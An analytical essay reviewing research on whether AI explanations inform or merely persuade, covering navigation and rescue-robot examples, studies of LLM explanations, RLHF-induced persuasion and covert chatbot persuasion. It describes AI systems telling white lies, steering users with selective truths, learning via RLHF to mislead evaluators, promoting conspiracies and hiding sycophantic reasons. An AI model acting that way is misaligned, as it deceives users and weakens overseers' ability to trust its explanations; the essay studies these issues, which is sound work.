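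The judge is better protected than most people who receive explanations from an AI, because the prosecutor has to choose an investigation before knowing the result and can't hide the result afterwards. By contrast, a program searching for a minimal explanation already has all the facts when it picks which ones to mention, and the listener usually doesn't know how it picks them. The driver in the tunnel case would have to know that the app earned money from the ring road before he could become suspicious of a sentence that mentions only the bridge.

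### Telling informing from persuading

Both economic models and the tunnel case show that true statements alone can steer people. Checking whether each statement is true is therefore not enough to tell informing from persuading. Researchers have proposed several other tests, but each fails to detect some persuasion.

One test is whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's own model. According to *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a successful explanation should bring the user's internal model of the AI closer to the AI itself. The lies about the door fail this test. The tunnel case passes because the driver has one fewer false belief, yet he takes the slower road. If the test covers only the explanation's statements and not what the user believes afterwards, it can also miss false conclusions that users draw from accurate statements.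 In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), users drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support, and often didn't notice. Further explanations did not reliably help, because users still didn't know that their conclusions were unsupported.

Another test is whether people's acceptance depends on the decision being right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call explanations "persuasive but not informative" if they make people accept more answers regardless of whether the answers are correct. This test doesn't require access to the AI's model, so it also works for language models. It needs decisions with known right answers, and it can't judge a single explanation. It would also miss a robot that lied about the door only when its plan was the best one. The supervisor would accept the good plans and reject the bad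 ones, so the robot would get a perfect score. But he would believe that the door didn't exist, and might later send a rescue team the long way round after someone had cleared the rubble.

It is also possible to judge an explanation by what it does for the listener. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as information for someone with a decision to make, and evaluates it by how much it should improve that decision. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) sets a lower bar. It considers people who change their behaviour in response to an explanation of an automated decision, and looks for explanations that won't lead them to act against their own interests. In either case, the verdict depends on what one compares the outcome with. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in the *Online Appendix* to their paper, split the effect of persuasion into two parts:

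effect = (outcome with the true interpretation − outcome with the listener's own) + (outcome with the persuader's interpretation − outcome with the true one).

Suppose the bridge is closed. Without an explanation, the driver would go there, turn back and get home in 50 minutes. The ring road takes 34 minutes, and another road, which now has the sponsor's petrol stations, takes 40. The app says truthfully that the bridge is closed and falsely that there is a long traffic jam on the ring road, so the driver takes the sponsor's road. The explanation saves him (50 − 34) + (34 − 40) = 10 minutes, so it would pass a test that compares it with no explanation. Comparing it with an honest explanation would reveal the six minutes he loses because of the lie. But the lie about the door would pass even this stricter test, since it leads the supervisor to approve the best plan. It would fail only if the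 supervisor's goals included knowing the state of the building.

All of these tests except consent, which the listener gives, require information that the listener doesn't have, such as the AI's model, the right answer or the outcome of a different explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that designers should either rule out deception or get people's agreement in advance that the system may deceive them for the greater good. They compare this with medicine, where doctors once deceived patients routinely and support for the practice has fallen. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court held a surgeon responsible for not mentioning a 1–2 percent risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would otherwise have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also point out that a placebo works only while the patient trusts the doctor, and that this trust is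 likely to erode once people know that doctors prescribe placebos. A robot allowed to tell white lies would have the same problem, because its users would have reason to doubt its true explanations as well.

Consent may make deception more acceptable, but a supervisor who has agreed to hear white lies is no better informed when the robot tells him one. Knowing the persuader's methods fully does not always help either. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, yet she convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. She would convict just as many if she had agreed to the design in advance, and the innocent defendants would still not have agreed to it.

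## Do language model explanations inform or persuade?

The easiest test from the previous section to run as an experiment is whether people accept an AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones. An informative explanation widens that difference, while a merely persuasive one raises acceptance of both about equally and so increases over-reliance (accepting wrong answers).

Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, A the share of right answers that people accept, and B the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of answers they judge correctly is then

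p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − B).

If the AI is right half the time, this simplifies to 0.5 + (A − B)/2, so people do better only if the gap between A and B widens. At other values of p, persuasion alone can change accuracy. If the AI is right nine times out of ten and an explanation raises both A and B by ten percentage points, people's accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study therefore has to report A and B separately.

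The test measures whether an explanation is useful for judging answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this separately from whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's computation.

### Explanations of exam answers

Palod and colleagues ran this test on problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right.

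Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only R1's answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 generates before it answers, and the third saw the answer with a summary of that text. A different model was given R1's answer and wrote explanations for the last two groups. For the fourth group, it explained why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the fifth, it gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong.

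| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The precision and recall figures in the same paper imply slightly different values, such as 61 and 53 percent for the answer alone, but the pattern is the same.

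Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly. Even one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

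The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But false trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9 percent with one-sided explanations, 41.9 percent with traces and 40.9 percent with two-sided explanations.

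Unlike the others, two-sided explanations did not change the overall share of answers people accepted. Their readers accepted 57.3 percent, the same as people who saw no explanation, although the two groups accepted different answers. Traces raised the share to 64.5 percent. If these results held up in a larger study, the two-sided explanation would be the clearer case of informing without persuading.

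These results may not hold up, because each percentage in the table rests on only about 100 judgments, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for the comparisons. The gap grows by 15 points, from 6 to 21, but the 95 percent margin of error on that increase would be about 19 points either way if every judgment were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The study is too small to show whether any of these explanations inform people or merely persuade them.

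It is also unclear how reasons against an answer would help. In one example from the paper, R1 solved a calculus problem correctly, and the reasons for doubt were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or slip when integrating. These are general warnings, since there was no mistake to find. Readers could learn something from such reasons if the objections to wrong answers were more specific, but Palod and colleagues didn't test this.

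People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations, with no information about how R1 had reached its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

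As with the explanations of image labels, the ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge 72 percent of answers correctly with traces and 66 percent with two-sided explanations. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 percent correctly. The 72 and 66 percent figures aren't predictions, because people who knew the AI was that reliable would presumably accept more of its answers.

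### Arguments for wrong verdicts

In the exam study, the one-sided explanations supported both right and wrong answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, looked more closely at explanations that support false conclusions. They used GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw a reason for each.

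When the AI called a false headline true, the verdict alone raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. When the AI called a true headline false, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations were randomly assigned, so this is good evidence that the explanations made wrong verdicts more convincing.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. It rests on an unplanned comparison of how far people moved their ratings. People who already suspect that a headline is true can raise their rating only a little when the AI agrees with them, but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees. Someone who starts at 4 can go up by one point or down by three. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being better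 arguments.

One of the paper's trivia examples is also mistaken. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who changed their mind after reading this explanation was right to do so. The results above concern headlines, not trivia, and the researchers say they checked each explanation by hand.

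Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. They call an explanation invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. For example, one explanation for the headline that the broadcaster Newsmax plans to expand was that it backs Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Neither fact shows that it plans to expand. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking made no significant difference to how much explanations misled people, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

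### Persuasive wording

A more neutral tone might solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, based on a short table of facts about them. GPT-4o was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time. The 320 participants saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, then made their own prediction.

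People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive version had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme version had an even weaker one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group.

If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the formula for accuracy implies that people can follow it more often without becoming more accurate only if the acceptance rate for wrong predictions rises 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as the rate for right ones. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that wrong predictions accounted for a substantial part of the increase in acceptance. Accuracy may also have changed by an amount too small for the study to detect. Either way, these explanations come closer to mere persuasion than anything in the exam study.

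### A study in which explanations exposed errors

The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They split 80 university students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They picked the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

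| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanation relied on the AI more when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI's 60 percent, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

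Recovery here means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and then choosing the right one. Recoveries rose from 22 in 80 attempts to 38, but some of the increase could come from people who would have rejected the wrong answer anyway and now found the right one. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so only the difference in accuracy is clearly significant.

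The same researchers found no such benefit in puzzles where people had to find the missing picture in a pattern. Among 100 participants, those who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2 percent of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities from a specialised model recovered from 37.5 percent, though the differences between the groups were not significant. In a smaller study with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8 percent, but made people more confident.

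### Why the results differ

The explanations in the headline and prediction studies defended a single answer. For the LSAT questions, however, the researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options and showed the output unedited, so participants apparently read about the alternatives as well as the chosen answer. If the AI chose option B, a student who finds the comment on option C more convincing has a reason to reject B. The two-sided exam explanations also gave people material for challenging the AI's answer. Reasoning traces may sometimes do the same, since they can include doubts about the answer and checks on it.

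An explanation that comments on every option addresses the listener's foil, the alternative they had in mind, without anyone having to guess it. This is easy with four options, but a navigation app can't comment on every route.

It also matters whether the reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, but a table of facts about a student doesn't determine whether they will pass, because someone who studies hard and wants to go to university may still fail. The argument that this student will pass can be sensible even when the prediction is wrong, so even an honest explanation could do little to expose the error. People judging headlines had only their own knowledge in the experiment, though outside it they could have checked the facts.

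Having all the information on the page wasn't enough for the picture puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes, whereas LSAT questions are already verbal. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles and the researchers had to tell it how many there were.

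None of these studies changed one factor at a time. The LSAT experiment also used a newer model than the others, and a group of 20 people answering ten selected questions could produce an unusually good result by chance. A better test would use the same questions and AI answers throughout, and vary only whether the explanation covered one option or all of them.

### Training that rewards approval

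The planning programs in the previous section produced false explanations only after a programmer removed the rule against them. Language models have no such rule built into a search, and their training can favour persuasion even if nobody intends it.

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they approve of more likely. If people approve of an answer when they think it is right, the model's average reward is

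p × A + (1 − p) × B.

A model can increase approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Raising the share of right answers by ten percentage points increases approval by only a tenth of the gap between the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and the judges do no better than people who saw only the answers in the exam study, who accepted 60 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones. Raising the share of right answers by ten points would then increase approval by 0.6 points, while raising the acceptance rate for wrong answers by ten points would increase it by five. Training therefore rewards the model less for being right when people are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

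*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in an early experiment. People had three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. After training, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the reading questions and 18.3 percent for the programs. The researchers call this unintended sophistry. They also tried a method that examines a model's internal activity and can detect models deliberately trained to mislead, but it did not work on these models.

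These figures come from 2024 models and judges who were short of time, so they don't show how large the effect is in current models. The incentive should be weaker where a computer can check the answer, as with many programs and proofs, and stronger where the only signal is whether someone was satisfied, as is usually the case with explanations.

The prediction study is a more recent hint that persuasion doesn't need to be deliberate. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to give its prediction and explain it, and these neutral explanations increased reliance at least as much as those it was asked to make persuasive. The experiment doesn't show whether training caused this, since people may find almost any fluent reason convincing.

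### True claims and false ones

A model that sets out to persuade can also succeed without any special skill at deception. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a person either tried to change someone's mind or, for comparison, chatted about something neutral. On policy questions, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including former world champions.

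Most of this advantage seems to come from how much the AI can say. It averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Since the limit changed speed, length and content together, the experiment can't show that the claims were responsible.

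Listeners were almost unable to detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A listener who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes may be free to inspect them but have no realistic chance of doing so.

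A minimal explanation makes few claims, so a listener has a better chance of checking each one. But a short explanation can still be false, and the lie about the swimming-pool door was even shorter than the truth.

Policy questions don't have right answers the way exam questions do, so it is hard to say whether the listeners ended up better informed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, where this is easier to judge. They had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

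Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to the model that promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and came away trusting AI more. Some results did favour accuracy, since arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

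The most useful finding is that the model became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to give only accurate information. This instruction works like the rule in model reconciliation that every correction must agree with the AI's model, and it has similar limits. The model can leave out only the claims it can identify as false, and as the tunnel example showed, true statements can also mislead. The instruction also works only if the operator chooses to include it, so it doesn't protect people from an operator who wants to deceive them.

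### Open and covert persuasion

A system that persuades through its explanations would normally do so without telling the user. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared such covert persuasion with open persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

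Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't make its users have one.

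Openness probably doesn't explain why the open conversation worked better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave 1,500 people in Britain the same persuasive chatbot and found that telling people about its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The fullest disclosure was a label that quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. A more likely reason for the difference between 1 point and 21 is that the open conversation was all about the policy, while the covert arguments had to wait until the user raised it.

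Explanations combine the more worrying features of both. The user has asked a question and is paying attention to the answer, as in the open conversation, but no label warns them that the answer may serve another purpose. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. This argument applies less well to explanations, because an AI that gives advice already has an audience, while a political campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot.

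An explanation can change what someone does even if its persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. That decline matters a great deal to someone trying to win an election, but a driver who is told that the bridge is closed only has to believe it until he has passed the turning.

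## Measuring whether an explanation improved understanding

The persuasion experiments measured whether people accepted an answer or changed an opinion. A driver who takes the ring road because the app told him to would count as a success by either measure, even if he has no idea why the app chose it. Researchers have several tests that come closer to measuring understanding, but a misleading explanation can pass each of them.

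| Measure | What a good result shows | A misleading explanation that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal completeness | By the AI's estimate, the listener can find no better plan | The false claim that the swimming pool has no door on the engine-room side |
| Satisfaction | The listener likes the explanation | A polite sentence with no information in it |
| Judgement of the explained decision | The listener accepts good decisions and rejects bad ones | The same lie about the door, told only when the robot's plan is the best one |
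| Prediction of new behaviour | The listener can foresee what the AI will do | "The bridge is closed", from an app whose map is out of date |
| Later performance | The listener does better on another task | An explanation that leaves a mistake which the task doesn't expose |

The measures are ordered roughly by how much a good result establishes, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A driver can get home sooner by following the app without being able to predict anything it will do. A driver who believes the outdated map can predict the app's routes perfectly and still be wrong about the bridge.

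A program can check completeness without involving a listener, so it suits computational experiments. Satisfaction is also easy to measure with a questionnaire. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) discusses early evidence that placebic explanations can satisfy people about as well as informative ones. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content, such as "the app chose the ring road because its calculation ranked that route highest". The paper proposes using placebos, instead of no explanation, as the baseline for new methods. This is sensible, because otherwise a method gets credit for satisfaction that an empty explanation could also produce.

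Tests on people are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers ten years of literature. Its keyword search found 253 papers, or 1.39 percent of the total, that made claims about explaining things to humans. Only 128, or 0.70 percent, had tested their explanations on people, and some of those barely described the participants.

### The search-and-rescue map studies

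Researchers have tested model reconciliation on people. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues reported two studies based on the robot in the damaged building, and Sreedharan and colleagues included a fuller account in their 2021 paper.

In one study, participants played the robot. They saw an accurate map with a planned route, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best available. Each person did this for 12 routes. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the maps, which is a full model patch. The researchers told another ten to use as little information as possible, and these participants mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

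The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that full patches were popular because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time. Few people in either group gave a plan patch, which may not rule out other routes, so people did seem to consider which other routes the teammate might prefer.

The study can't show that people would choose to explain routes by annotating a map. The researchers taught everyone to annotate a map, told them to explain the routes with annotations, and then asked whether map updates had been necessary. Most people said yes. Sarwar cites the studies as showing that people understood these explanations and believed they were necessary, but people who have just been told to draw map updates are likely to call them necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the priming, and say they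 took map corrections as their starting point and wanted to compare different kinds.

Participants were less sure that map updates were sufficient, and some volunteered extra comments, which are more informative. A few compared the route's cost with that of alternatives, or argued against a particular route the teammate might have in mind. These people combined correcting beliefs with giving reasons, which the theory treats as separate approaches.

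In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a possibly outdated map and the robot's route, and had to say whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, though none of the routes was impossible.

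Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. This is weaker evidence for complete explanations, because the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored perfectly. The better evidence comes from the four or five maps (the papers give both figures) on which a plan patch could show only that the route worked. Participants who received a plan patch there tended to call the route workable rather than best, which blind trust would not have produced. The researchers counted this answer as correct, even though the robot's route really was the best, because they were testing whether people drew the conclusion that the explanation supported.

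About 40 percent of the time, people did not ask for an explanation when the route looked suboptimal on their map, although under the theory they should have. The researchers excluded these cases from the accuracy results, reasoning that these people may have pictured the task differently from how it appeared on the screen. That is reasonable for testing the algorithm, but the good results therefore cover only cases in which people noticed something to ask about.

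As mentioned earlier, people also asked about a third of the time when the route already looked best on their map. The scoring rules make this sensible. Suppose someone has a probability p of judging the route correctly without help. Their expected score is

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20,

while an explanation that settles the matter gives them 50 − 5 = 45. Asking is better unless p is above 65/70, or about 0.93. A person who is 80 percent sure of their own route-finding should therefore ask, even if their map contains no relevant mistake.

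By the same calculation, asking would usually have been worthwhile, which makes it harder to understand why participants didn't ask more often. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people often failed to see that the route was suboptimal. Someone who overlooks the shorter route sees nothing that needs explaining. The 2018 report also found that participants fell into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other.

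Both studies were small, and the researchers removed the answers of five of the 27 people recruited for the first because they had misunderstood the instructions. The counts in the second are also unclear. The 2018 report lists 382 cases that needed an explanation, 25 compromise routes and 40 explicable ones, or 447 in total, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324. Even if there were 40 explicable cases and every response were independent, the figure of "about a third" would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

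The maps also simplified the problem. They differed only in which passages were open, not in the robot's abilities or goals, and the researchers knew each listener's starting map because they had supplied it. The studies give some evidence that people can use a short correction once the AI knows what they believe, but they don't show that an AI could find out what people believe.

### Predicting what the AI will do next

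Simulatability is how well someone can predict a system's behaviour, especially on new inputs, after reading its explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can use it to predict the model's refusals. A high simulatability score therefore shows that the explanation describes the system well, but the system may still behave badly.

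People can often guess what a system will do without an explanation, so a test has to subtract what they would have got right anyway. In the procedure from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same text. The predictor predicts the model's answer to the new question, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. The change in accuracy is the simulatability gain.

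Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For the smallest language model tested, explanations raised accuracy from 65.73 to 69.51 percent. That is a gain of 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27 (100 − 65.73), so the normalised gain is 3.78 / 34.27, or 11.03 percent. The explanations therefore removed about a ninth of the errors. Had accuracy started at 90 percent, the same 3.78 points would have removed more than a third.

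A normalised gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse. Predictors usually can't reach a gain of 100 percent, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. For one model with a normalised gain of 35.6 percent, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could reach only 77.8 percent.

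### Three studies of language models

Three papers from 2026 used this approach and reached different conclusions. Hong and Roth (2026) published *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* in January, and Mayne and colleagues published their study in February. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found odd behaviour by running models on real users' requests, then tested explanations of it.

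| | Hong and Roth | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | answered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions | made yes-or-no predictions from records, such as whether a patient has heart disease | behaved unexpectedly in open-ended conversations |
| What the predictor had to foresee | its answer to an altered question | its answer for a similar record | whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour |
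| Who predicted | 28 people and two language models | five language models | five language models |
| Result | people gained 2 points; the weaker model about 30 and the stronger about 15 | normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent | no gain from ordinary explanations; trained ones helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones |

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair came from real data and usually differed from the first in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Explanations helped on average for every model.

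Most of this gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own reasons. But a plausible reason for the same answer from another model provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

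Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. Without an explanation, they expected the model to change its answer in 17 to 39 percent of the cases in which it didn't. With an explanation, this fell to 12 to 20 percent. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound firm. Hong and Roth's judges mostly tended to assume the opposite, that the model would repeat its first answer, and explanations usually made them less likely to do so.

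The averages also include some bad cases. For 5 to 15 percent of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue. The normalised gain averaged 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, where it was as low as −30.4 percent for one model.

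### What happened with people

Of the three papers, only Hong and Roth's tested human listeners. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalised gain of about 5 percent. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The evidence is weak for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. The accuracy figures come from 700 judgements with explanations and 700 without. If every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points either way, so the true effect could well be zero. Reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 9,000 judgements in each condition. The change in accuracy also ranged from a loss of two points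 to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers had altered the question.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned free school lunches for eligible students, which helped a participant predict the answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but uninformative about the new question. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

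### Explaining surprising behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that seemed odd, then changed the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrongly described the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused it.

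The researchers then asked two models, one small and one large, to explain their behavior, and gave the explanations to predictors that could already see the whole conversation. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five predictors. In a separate test, three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help either.

Training the models on the results of earlier investigations made their explanations more specific but often wrong. These explanations helped the weakest predictors and misled the strongest, which had already predicted well from the conversation alone. The test may score some explanations too low, because correctly identifying the main cause may not be enough to predict what a particular edit would do.

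Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the February results because the tasks differed, and the details of the tasks support this. In a table of medical facts, the sensible reasons for an answer are often the model's actual reasons, which would explain why another model's explanation worked almost as well. But Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that looked strange, so a sensible reason was more likely to be wrong. The false causes in their test were also ones an AI investigator had found plausible enough to try.

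In another of their examples, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who believed the reasoning would have wrongly expected the order to make no difference.

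People are most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, so the August results are a better guide to those cases than an average over routine ones. The results come from language models, though, rather than human listeners.

### Training models to be predictable

Simulatability can also be used as a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its written reasoning helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. They did this separately for two kinds of change.

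In one test, researchers added a cue to the question, such as the user's own opinion, and the predictor had to work out whether the model would have answered differently without it. Training the model improved these predictions by about 35 points, on a score that rewards detecting the cue's influence without reporting influence that isn't there. In one example, training made the model more open about its flattery but didn't stop it. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model still agreed, but wrote that it would adjust its response to align with the user's perspective.

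The other kind of change was more general, such as asking the same question about something else. Here training improved predictions by only about two points, and in two of the four question sets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers rather than its reasoning. Hase and Potts could tell because they also tested a predictor that saw the original answer but not the reasoning. If that predictor also improves, the model has become easier to predict, but its explanations haven't necessarily improved.

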